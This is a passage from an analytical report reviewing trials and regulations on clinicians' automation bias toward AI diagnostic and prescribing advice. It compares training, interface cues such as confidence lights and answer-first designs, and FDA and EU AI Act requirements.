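The trial also had no group working without AI, so it cannot separate the harm done by flawed advice from the help given by sound advice. A physician who sees that the suggestion of ALS is wrong and works out the diagnosis alone has not over-relied on the AI, but she will probably still score lower than a physician who received a sound recommendation for the same patient. Qazi and colleagues attribute the 28-point loss to automation bias, but part of it may be help that the first group didn't get.

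An earlier trial by the same group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (*Nature Health*, 2026), found that such help can make a large difference. The researchers trained 60 physicians in AI, then randomly assigned them to work with or without a language model. According to the university's announcement (LUMS), the training again took 20 hours and covered how to recognise when the AI is wrong. The comparison group could use any other resource, such as PubMed or Google without its AI summaries, according to the registry entry, Veeva's *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among medical doctors*.

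Among the 58 physicians who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% on average and those without it scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

That gain is almost as large as the 28 points inferred for each flawed case. The two figures can't simply be subtracted, because the tests were probably not equally hard. Physicians with unaltered AI advice averaged 71.4% in one trial and 84.9% in the other. But the lack of helpful advice could account for much of the loss.

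The lack of helpful advice is unlikely to explain the whole 14-point difference in the Pakistani trial. Unlike that trial, Jabbour's experiment with 457 American clinicians measured how well they worked unaided, and biased advice pushed them 11.3 points below that level. Wrong advice can therefore do harm beyond withholding help. Automation bias probably survived the training in the Pakistani trial, though its effect may be smaller than the 14-point difference suggests.

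### Why the gain in the other trial does not settle the matter

Both groups in the trial with 60 physicians had taken the AI training, and the group that also had the model did much better. That difference came from having the model, so the trial doesn't show that the training works, although its abstract says the result underscores the need for AI education.

The gain is also weak evidence about how physicians handle flawed advice, because the researchers did not vary whether the advice was right, and the model was good at these cases. Working alone, it outscored the physicians who used it by 11.5 points, which puts its score at about 83%. A physician who copied its answers without reading them would have accepted every error it made and still scored about 40 points more than the average physician without it.

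The physicians evidently did not copy all of the model's answers, or their scores would have matched the model's. They may have rejected some good advice, or not asked for it. LUMS reports that physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases. Qazi says these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. This suggests the physicians kept using their own judgement, which is encouraging. However, the score has several parts, so a physician could beat the model by proposing a better next test while still accepting its wrong diagnosis.

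This trial can also be loosely compared with an American one, reported by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, in which physicians did not take a 20-hour course first. Access to a language model made no significant difference in that trial, with median scores of 76% with it and 74% without. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* says recent work suggests language models may help more when physicians also get AI literacy training.

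The scores do not support that explanation well. The groups with AI did about equally well, with a median of 76% in the American trial and a mean of 71.4% in the Pakistani one. The groups without AI differed much more, at 74% and 42.6%. The Pakistani physicians may have gained more because they had more room to improve. The trials also used different versions of the model, so nobody can tell from them what the course contributed.

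### A trial that could measure the effect of training

To find out whether training reduces over-reliance, researchers would have to assign it at random. Comparing physicians who chose to take a course with those who did not would be misleading, because people who volunteer for 20 hours of lessons on AI probably differ from their colleagues in other ways. Ideally, the untrained group would first take an equally long course on something else, so that both groups spent the same amount of time with the researchers. They could then take the AI course after the trial.

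Every participant would then judge some cases with correct advice, some with incorrect advice and some with none. The cases without advice would show how many errors participants make on their own, and whether the course had simply made them more careful diagnosticians.

Let R and W again be the shares of right and wrong recommendations that a group accepts. The effect of training on how well people tell the two apart is:

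Effect = (R − W) for the trained − (R − W) for the untrained

Suppose the untrained group accepts 90% of correct recommendations and 50% of incorrect ones, a gap of 40 percentage points. The table gives some possible results for the trained group.

| Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Effect | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | +20 points | Training helps people recognise wrong advice |
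| 70% | 30% | 0 | Training makes people suspicious of all advice |
| 98% | 50% | +8 points | People use good advice more but are no safer from bad advice |
| 98% | 58% | 0 | Training makes people follow all advice more readily |
| 90% | 50% | 0 | Training does nothing, or the trial is too small to detect its effect |

A trial that showed participants only wrong advice could not distinguish the first two results, so a hospital might pay for a course that mainly taught its staff to reject advice. If a trial used a tool that is usually right and reported only overall accuracy, the third and fourth results could look like successes.

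The trial would need more participants than Qazi and colleagues had. A group of 22 physicians who each see three wrong recommendations yields 66 decisions on wrong advice. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in W from 50% to 30% requires about 90 such decisions per group. Detecting a fall to 40% requires about 385, or nearly 130 clinicians per group at three decisions each. In practice, both numbers would be somewhat higher, because decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar.

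### Has anyone compared trained and untrained clinicians?

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared how trained and untrained clinicians, pharmacists or health students respond to wrong AI advice. A later study by Qazi's group, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested on-screen prompts with another 72 physicians, but all of them also had AI training. The pill-checking experiments varied the AI's advice and its display, and gave all the pharmacists the same introduction. Aru and others did compare people with and without a short lesson, and found that it did not reduce over-reliance on wrong ChatGPT answers, but their participants were school students.

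Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, came close to testing whether clinicians trained in AI still follow flawed recommendations. In their study, 185 second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Sixty-five students became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups gave the AI higher influence ratings than the students whose accuracy stayed the same, so students could apparently tell that the AI had influenced them, but not whether it had made them more or less accurate. Because every student attended the lecture, the study can't show whether more than 26 would have become less accurate without it.

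Other studies measured what clinicians already knew about AI. This is weaker evidence, because those with prior knowledge may also differ from the rest in age, specialty or confidence.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 physicians treated a mannequin simulating a patient with sepsis in a simulated ward. Each saw four safe and two unsafe dose recommendations, which the researchers had written but presented as coming from an AI system. Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion. Earlier experience with AI had no effect on the main results.

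That experience meant involvement in AI research, which is different from a course on judging AI advice. Only eight of the physicians (21%) had it, and together they saw 16 unsafe recommendations. A study this small could easily miss a real benefit. The unsafe doses were also extreme, so knowledge of intensive care was probably enough to recognise most of them.

Festor and colleagues had a researcher play the bedside nurse and try to persuade physicians to accept unsafe AI recommendations, and two junior physicians gave in. The researchers suspect that a short briefing on AI's benefits, limits and legal position would have prevented this, but they did not test one.

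In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) studied a larger sample of 223 dermatologists. Each classified 24 skin lesions before and after seeing AI advice, which was wrong for five of them. Neither enjoyment of technology nor confidence in handling it predicted how much or how appropriately the dermatologists relied on the advice. These traits are only rough stand-ins for AI knowledge, since someone can enjoy technology without knowing how AI models fail.

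A general willingness to trust technology affected people's decisions through their trust in the system. People who were more willing to trust technology switched to correct advice more often, but they also abandoned correct answers more often when the advice was wrong. People with longer medical experience did both less often, so neither trait simply made people better at telling good advice from bad.

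A course that mainly taught caution would also have suited these dermatologists poorly. Their unaided accuracy was 63%, and they knew that the AI was right on about 80% of cases. Yet when they were first wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer only 10% of the time. When they were first right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 86% of the time. They lost far more accuracy by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, so a hospital should find out whether its staff trust the AI too much or too little before it decides what to teach them.

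### Confidence, concern and checking

Most studies of AI teaching in medicine ask participants how they feel afterwards. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop in which residents compared a language model's answers about an invented patient and learned a method for appraising them. The share who felt confident appraising AI output rose from 60.4% to 79.5%. The share who worried about inaccurate predictions also rose, from 69.8% to 88.6%, which might make residents check AI output more.

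But 53 residents answered the anonymous survey before the workshop and only 44 answered it afterward. The percentages correspond to 32 confident residents before and 35 after, so much of the apparent rise could have come from less confident residents not returning the survey. Nobody tested whether the residents could spot a wrong answer. *Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students*, which describes a three-hour workshop, didn't test this either. It measured AI literacy by asking the students to rate their own.

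The national survey *Medical Student Experiences With ChatGPT* found that students who said they understood AI better also said they double-checked and edited ChatGPT's output more often. This is consistent with the idea that AI knowledge protects users from flawed recommendations. But both answers are self-reported, and students who consider themselves well informed may also like to think of themselves as careful. Many participants said they checked half the time or less.

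Pharmacy students seem aware that they lack the skill to deal with incorrect AI output. In *Adoption of artificial intelligence tools among pharmacy students in Syria*, students rated their ability to do this at 2.68, below the midpoint of the scale, but rated AI tools as easy to learn, at 3.57. A course that mostly teaches prompt writing would improve what students already find easy.

Clinicians taught to doubt flawed recommendations might still follow them. In Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, 59 nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 AI recommendations, 11 of which were wrong. They trusted the wrong ones less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them. They also rejected 16% of the right ones. After every decision they learned whether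 the recommendation had been correct, so they had plenty of evidence that the AI was often wrong. The study did not compare people with and without AI training, but its result is a reason to judge a course by what clinicians accept and reject, even if it changes how much they trust the advice.

Knowing how AI fails is also of limited use without the relevant medical knowledge. In *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful for evaluating AI outputs?*, about eight weeks before their exams, only 56% of 148 students had the subject knowledge they needed to appraise a language model's answers. A course on AI could have taught the physicians in Pakistan to check whether anyone had done the electromyogram, but they needed medical knowledge to see that the antibodies pointed to myasthenia gravis.

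## What can the design of the interface do that a tutorial cannot?

Unlike a tutorial, which comes before the decision, an interface can act at each decision and use that patient's record. A pharmacist who took a tutorial in March may forget by June to check the date of the kidney test before accepting "confirm". The software has that date and could display it beside every "confirm".

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes a similar distinction in research on diagnostic error. Educational strategies teach clinicians about common errors in advance, while cognitive forcing functions interrupt them as they decide, for example with a checklist or a compulsory pause. The paper cites medical studies in which forcing functions improved diagnosis more than teaching did. But clinicians can apply what they learn to other tools, whereas a checklist helps only with the tool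 it is built into.

### A traffic light beside the advice

Trained physicians scored 14 points lower in the Pakistani trial when half of the AI's recommendations were flawed. The same researchers then ran a trial that kept the training requirement but changed the interface. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could open a panel with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. The trial's registration required participants to have already had at least ten hours of training, including practice in evaluating a model's answers.

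One group, chosen at random, saw two extra cues in the panel. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets. The second was a numerical rating and a traffic light for the current recommendation. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the light's colour.

| Light | Average confidence of the three models |
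|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's accuracy on the test sets |
| Orange | Above that accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

Suppose ChatGPT's test accuracy is 85%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 55% average 80%, so the light is red. Ratings of 95%, 95% and 70% average 87%, so it is orange, even though one model gave a rating of only 70%.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be large or barely noticeable.

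The abstract gives one average for all six cases and no separate effects for wrong and right advice. Half of the cases had flawed advice, so the two effects must satisfy:

(Change on flawed cases + change on sound cases) ÷ 2 = 7.6 points

Very different pairs of effects fit this equation. The last column shows what each pair would mean for a tool that is wrong in one case in twenty.

| Change on sound cases | Change on flawed cases | Average change with a tool that is wrong on 5% of cases |
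|---|---|---|
| +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 |
| 0 | +15.2 | +0.8 |
| −5 | +20.2 | −3.7 |

In the first row, the cues made physicians more careful in general. In the second, they helped only with flawed advice. In the third, they also made physicians doubt good advice, so a hospital with a reliable tool would get worse results with the cues than without them. The second row seems the most natural reading, since an effective cue should change little when the advice is sound, but we can't confirm it from the average.

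The trial also tested both cues together. The accuracy figure may have contributed little, or even encouraged over-reliance, because ChatGPT's advice was wrong far more often in the trial than it would be on a standard test.

### What if the light is wrong?

The light probably detects planted errors more easily than real ones. GPT-5.1 might well have diagnosed the altered cases correctly by itself, and would then give the altered advice a low rating. It is more likely to rate its own mistakes highly. The other two models may make the same mistakes, since they were trained on much of the same text as GPT-5.1.

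An error under a green or orange light could be harder to catch than one with no light. Suppose a pharmacist normally accepts 10 of 20 wrong recommendations. With the light, the pharmacist accepts only 20% of those marked red but 80% of the others, because the absence of red is reassuring. The pharmacist then accepts about 6 errors if the light marks 16 of the 20 red, but about 11 if it marks only 8, which is more than with no light. On these invented figures, the light has to mark more than half of the errors red to be better than no light.

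A fixed accuracy figure can also become wrong when a system deteriorates. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) told 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students that an AI system for classifying heart sounds was 96% accurate. The participants then judged 40 recordings as normal or abnormal. The researchers set the system's advice to be correct for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

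Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, but their average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Just six of the 48 later mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the 96% figure led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Every participant saw the same figure, so the experiment can't confirm this.

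### Asking physicians to judge the AI

A simpler measure is to ask users whether they think the AI is right. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu tried this with 20 physicians in Japan, most of them early in their careers (*Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, 2024). Each physician read 20 medical histories that patients had entered on a tablet, each with a list of ten possible diagnoses from an AI system. The list included the right diagnosis in half of the cases. Physicians had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses, and ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the list contained the right one.

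The physicians who answered this question diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others. The difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval, converted to percentage points, runs from a benefit of about 4 points to a loss of about 13, so a large benefit is unlikely.

Their answers suggest why the question did not help:

| | Physician said the diagnosis was on the list | Physician said it was not |
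|---|---|---|
| It was on the list (100 judgements) | 87 | 13 |
| It was not on the list (100 judgements) | 64 | 36 |

The physicians said yes 151 times out of 200, although yes was the right answer only 100 times. They missed almost two-thirds of the bad lists. At the end, they also tended to rate the AI's accuracy higher than the control group did (72.5% versus 45%), though this difference was not significant either. Saying yes repeatedly may have strengthened their trust.

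Physicians diagnosed the patient correctly 54.5% of the time when they judged the list correctly, compared with 20.8% when they misjudged it. Sakamoto and colleagues see this as a sign that better calibration could improve diagnosis. But a correct diagnosis could also help physicians judge the list, since a physician who recognises appendicitis only has to check whether it is there.

Unlike the traffic light, the question gave physicians no new information. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest telling users the system's accuracy, warning them when they seem to trust it too much, or asking them a more specific question, such as which findings do not fit the AI's diagnoses.

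### Answering before seeing the advice

An interface can also make users think about the case before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of doing this in 2021. Their 199 crowd workers looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

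The table combines the three forcing designs because they did not differ significantly from each other. It covers only the choice of ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, although participants still did much worse than people without AI on the meals where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that forcing also made participants less accurate when the AI was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes this drawback.

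The size of the cost follows roughly from the table. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so accuracy on the other three-quarters must have been about 72% with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right:

Break-even accuracy = 19 ÷ (19 + 5) = 79%

If these effects stayed the same, forcing would lower overall accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 79% of the time.

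Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from forcing, as measured by scores for both the ingredient and its substitute. For the ingredient alone, they gained 21 points on wrong advice and the others gained 17. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a psychiatry experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who do not enjoy demanding mental work.

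Newer tests with clinicians are not encouraging. Half of the participants in the heart-sound experiment had to classify each recording before they saw the advice. Overall they did no better than the others. On the last ten recordings, where all the advice was wrong, they did worse, at 52% correct compared with 65%. (Those recordings also came with mismatched sound and pictures, which may have affected the result.)

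This group's first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, but participants became less confident in them. When the AI's reliability fell, their final answers were less accurate than their first ones, so writing down an answer first does little to protect users who then abandon it.

The order also made little overall difference when the AI was good. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 70 American physicians used a customised version of GPT-4 that gave its assessment either before or after theirs. The software then compared the two assessments and commented on where they disagreed. Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, which was not a statistically significant difference. With conventional resources alone, they scored 75%. For the final diagnosis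 and next steps, however, they scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first.

GPT-4 scored higher on these cases than physicians without it, so seeing its advice early was more likely to help than to mislead. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in that advice, which limits what their trial can show about over-reliance. The trial did reveal a flaw in some answer-first designs, because its software passed the physician's answer to the model before the model gave its own. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first and 3% when the AI went first. A physician could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. A better design would save the physician's answer without showing it to the model.

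*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects to forcing on a more basic ground: the explanation still covers only the machine's own decision. It proposes helping users test their own hypotheses instead. For a prescription, the screen might list the evidence for and against a full dose and leave out the "confirm".

### What eight doctors designed

In 2021, Naiseh and colleagues asked eight doctors to design better explanation screens for the prescription tool. The doctors met online in two groups of four, for about two hours each. The researchers first presented the mistakes they had seen in the think-aloud study. The doctors then discussed the tool, sketched their own versions and criticised each other's sketches.

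The researchers drew five design principles from these sessions and the think-aloud study. One was to support training, and the table shows the other four, with risks the researchers point out.

| Principle | Example | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Tell users that several experts used the explanation to judge the recommendation | Users may copy others and simply follow the recommendation |
| Breaking habits | Show the explanation before the recommendation | Letting users customise the screen can create new habits |
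| Guiding attention | Use colours and arrows to lead users through the explanation | The guidance may itself push users towards accepting or rejecting |
| Friction | Warn users who have spent very little time on the explanation | Users may feel coerced and reject the explanations altogether |

The doctors mostly wanted screens that were quicker to read, which can conflict with careful checking. One wanted to see only factors with at least 15% influence. For the patient with 60 billion platelets per litre, the three bars account for 81%, 14% and 5% of the total, so only the platelet bar would remain. With another patient, this cutoff could hide the one bar that might help a doctor notice an error.

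The doctor who proposed this filter also wanted a label saying that a medical expert had validated the explanation, because it would be "handy to make people trust the explanation". Such a label might raise trust whether or not the recommendation was right. Another doctor suggested something more useful for calibration, a notice that the patient's profile might lack information. For the patient whose kidneys failed this week, the notice could show that the last kidney test was a month old.

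Naiseh and colleagues say that the ideas from the sessions need experimental testing, and their study did not measure reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) nevertheless cites the study among its sources for the claim that friction, such as an extra click, reduces reliance.

In 2024, Naiseh and four co-authors turned this work into C-XAI, a method for designing explanation screens. It provides templates and guidance for involving users and other interested people in the design. A two-stage evaluation suggested that the method can help designers plan for calibrated trust, but this does not show that clinicians make better decisions with the resulting screens.

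### Where is the extra effort worthwhile?

Forcing users to wait for a recommendation, or to answer before seeing it, takes time. A 30-second wait before each of 100 recommendations adds 50 minutes. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians took 57 seconds longer per case when they had to answer first, but this difference was not statistically significant. It rose to 92 seconds and became significant when the analysis excluded six participants who did not follow the instructions.

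Annoyance is harder to measure. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5) but did not like them significantly less. However, they used each design for only 13 meals. A pharmacist who faces the same pause all day may learn to look away until it ends, much as clinicians learn to dismiss alerts.

Comfort is also a poor guide. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and others in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a chatbot. They felt more confident and found the work easier with the chatbot, even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one.

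A hospital could reduce these costs by using forcing only where the tool is weak. In the earlier example, the tool was right on 60% of prescriptions for the 20 patients with failing kidneys and on 95% of the other 80. Applying the effects from the meal experiment to the two groups gives:

Failing kidneys: 0.40 × 19 − 0.60 × 5 = +4.6 points

Other patients: 0.05 × 19 − 0.95 × 5 = −3.8 points

How lay people choose ingredients is weak evidence of what pharmacists will do, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact figures. Pausing only for the 20 kidney patients would take 10 minutes instead of 50 and cover 8 of the tool's 12 errors. It would still miss a patient whose record wrongly suggests healthy kidneys, so the software should also flag old tests.

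The interface can also make the AI's advice easier to check instead of harder to accept. *AI Watchdog* summarises five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. If the interface displays the test date, the pharmacist can read it in almost no time instead of searching the record.

Users still need some instruction in how to interpret such measures. Pharmacists who saw a histogram of the pill checker's uncertainty lost trust in it when it was unsure but right. Users could misread an orange light in the same way. A tutorial could explain that orange means "check this" and that even green advice can be wrong. The light would then remind users of the lesson at each decision.

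The trial with 72 physicians offers some support for this combination, because the cues improved the scores of people who already had training. But the trial had no untrained group, so the cues might have worked just as well without the course. Many hospitals buy their software and may be unable to change its screens, so a tutorial may be the only one of these measures they can introduce themselves.

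## What explanation and training do regulators and professional bodies require?

Since February 2025, European Union law has required hospitals to address their staff's AI literacy. The US federal statute on decision support software does not require hospitals to train anyone, but it exempts some software from regulation on the assumption that clinicians can judge the basis of its advice for themselves.

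### The American exemption

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software can count as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision support software from that category. Software is excluded only if it meets four conditions, which the FDA interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The right-hand column shows how they apply to the prescription tool.

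| Condition | Does the prescription tool meet it? |
|---|---|
| It does not process a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or monitor | Yes, because it uses results already in the record |
| It displays or analyses medical information | Yes |
| It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional | Probably, though a bare "confirm" or "reject" is a borderline case |
| It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", and not rely primarily on them | That depends on the screen and the documentation |

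The first condition excludes any software that reads X-rays, mammograms or photographs of skin lesions. Such software is a device no matter how good its heatmap is, so the exemption matters mainly for tools that work from the written record.

In the FDA's view, software that gives one specific output or directive does not meet the third condition. But where only one option is clinically appropriate, and the software meets the other conditions, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. One of its examples of exempt software, a program that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin, resembles the prescription tool.

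The fourth condition is where the law assumes that clinicians can use an explanation. The current guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued on 6 January. It is not binding, and a developer may meet the condition in another way. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give:

- the intended use, users and patients
- the inputs, how to obtain them, and how good the data must be
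- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including any groups of patients for whom its performance is untested or highly variable
- relevant facts about the patient in question, including missing or unexpected data

Most of this information is about the model's weaknesses, which pathologists also asked to know about when Cai and colleagues interviewed them. The FDA wants clinicians to be able to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the record to a guideline's criteria, and it wants the advice to be based on data points that the intended user understands. It does not insist on factor weights or counterfactuals. A SHAP chart alone would be hard to defend by the FDA's standard, because its units can confuse clinicians.

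One of the FDA's examples describes software that suggests follow-up for people with chronic lung disease, based on their age and how far they walk each day. The software identifies the measurement and its date. A prescription tool built the same way would have helped the patient whose kidneys failed this week, because it would have shown that the kidney test was a month old.

### Time and training are assumed

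The FDA's definition of automation bias includes both following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. The second error is close to what Karraz and Shahin call AI omission trust. The agency reasons that the bias grows when people have to act urgently, because they have no time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the fourth condition, whatever it displays.

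Earlier guidance placed this limit under the third condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the move doesn't change the agency's overall approach and that the FDA still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical. This gap matters for pharmacists because a routine chemotherapy prescription is not an emergency, but a pharmacist with thirty more waiting may have no more time to read an explanation than a doctor in intensive care.

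For software that qualifies, the guidance assumes that users are prepared. In an example about ranking chemotherapy drugs, the FDA expects the user to have "sufficient time and training" to assess the clinical studies behind the ranking. Nobody has to provide that training or check that it worked. The training is also medical and scientific, and doesn't cover how AI systems fail.

The condition concerns what the software is intended to do, so a developer could meet it with clear documentation even if pharmacists still accepted half of the tool's wrong recommendations. The FDA says that some developers may need usability testing to check whether their design meets the condition. Testing users with planted wrong recommendations would be far more informative than asking them whether they had understood the screen, but the guidance does not specify either.

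### The European literacy duty, weakened in 2026

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems or have them developed, from deployers, who use them at work. A software company would typically be the provider of a prescription tool, and a hospital its deployer. Article 4 requires both to take steps to support their staff's AI literacy. It covers AI systems in general, including chatbots not classified as high-risk.

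The original article obliged organisations to ensure AI literacy among their staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced this with a weaker duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". Under the new article, organisations need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. According to the regulation's preamble, the old duty did not suit every kind of organisation and was a burden on smaller firms in particular.

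Organisations still have to consider what their staff already know, where they use the AI, and the people it affects. A hospital that gave its oncology pharmacists the same slides as its billing department would have trouble defending that training. But a lecture on how AI can go wrong with prescriptions would probably meet the requirement, even if the pharmacists accepted just as many wrong recommendations afterwards.

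### Instructions, oversight and competence

Stricter rules will apply to high-risk systems. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the device before it is sold. A prescription checker could well count as high-risk.

Providers will have to supply instructions for use. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must state the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it. "When appropriate", they must also give its performance for particular groups of patients. A pharmacist could learn from them, for example, that the tool is right on only 60% of prescriptions for people with failing kidneys. The instructions must also include, "where applicable", information that helps to explain or interpret the output. A tool that explains none of its recommendations could therefore still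 comply, as long as hospitals can interpret its output and use it appropriately.

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, covers human oversight. It requires providers to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can, "as appropriate and proportionate", understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly with the tools available, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially for systems that give recommendations for people to act on.

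Awareness of automation bias is a modest aim, because a pharmacist could explain the bias perfectly and still accept the next wrong "confirm". Similarly, clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study often accepted advice they trusted less.

The article allows measures that the provider builds into the system and measures that the provider leaves to the hospital, so in principle either a better screen or a tutorial could count.

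The European Commission's *Article 26* requires hospitals to follow the system's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". Where hospitals control the data that go into the system, they must make sure the data are relevant, which arguably rules out using a kidney test too old to reflect the patient's current condition. They must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Depending on what the logs record, a hospital might use them to work out how often its pharmacists accept wrong recommendations, but the article does not require this.

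### When do these rules apply?

None of the high-risk rules for medical devices applies yet. The 2026 regulation postponed Articles 13, 14 and 26 by a year for AI in products such as medical devices, but did not change their wording.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original literacy duty begins to apply |
| 27 July 2026 | The weaker literacy duty replaces it |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where device law can stand in for parts of the AI Act |
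| 2 August 2028 | Articles 13, 14 and 26 begin to apply to high-risk AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

The 2027 deadline concerns overlap between the AI Act and medical device law. Where device law already protects patients at least as well, the Commission can limit certain requirements of the AI Act, including those on instructions and oversight design. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so the hospital would still have to choose competent people to oversee the system.

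The rules leave a larger gap for older systems. If a company first sells a prescription checker in 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the high-risk rules will not apply to the checker in August 2028, and the company can keep selling new copies of the same model. A private hospital might use such a tool for years without having to meet these duties.

Medical devices may also become exempt from most of the Act. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of the EU's medical device law that would move devices to Section B, a different list in the AI Act. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements would then no longer apply by default, though the Commission could bring particular ones back through later legislation. As the Act now stands, only a few provisions cover high-risk AI in Section B products.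 These do not include Articles 13, 14 and 26 or, on a literal reading, the literacy duty in Article 4.

The European Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing and inspection companies, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the point about exemptions doesn't depend on that. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that Parliament was due to vote in December 2026. The member states' governments must also agree before the law can change.

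### What health bodies recommend

Professional and accrediting bodies can be more specific than legislators about what staff should learn. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group. The guidance recommends that staff receive role-specific training on the AI tools they use, as well as general education about AI.

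In England, a 2022 report by the NHS AI Lab and Health Education England (now part of NHS England) similarly proposed basic AI education for all health workers, more advanced teaching for some roles, and training on particular products.

Both bodies recommend combining general knowledge with instruction on the system in use, which is more than Article 4 requires. But their recommendations do not oblige a hospital to test whether its staff can recognise wrong advice.

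### Would a course that changes nothing be enough?

Suppose a hospital's pharmacists accept 50% of wrong recommendations both before and after a course it runs. The table gives the likely position under each rule once that rule applies.

| Rule | Kind of training | Would the course be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| American exemption | None required; the user's training is assumed | The question does not arise |
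| Article 4, AI literacy | General, adapted to staff and setting | Almost certainly |
| Article 13, instructions for use | None, but the provider must supply system-specific information | The question does not arise |
| Article 14, human oversight | System-specific understanding and awareness of automation bias | Probably, if the provider has made effective oversight possible |
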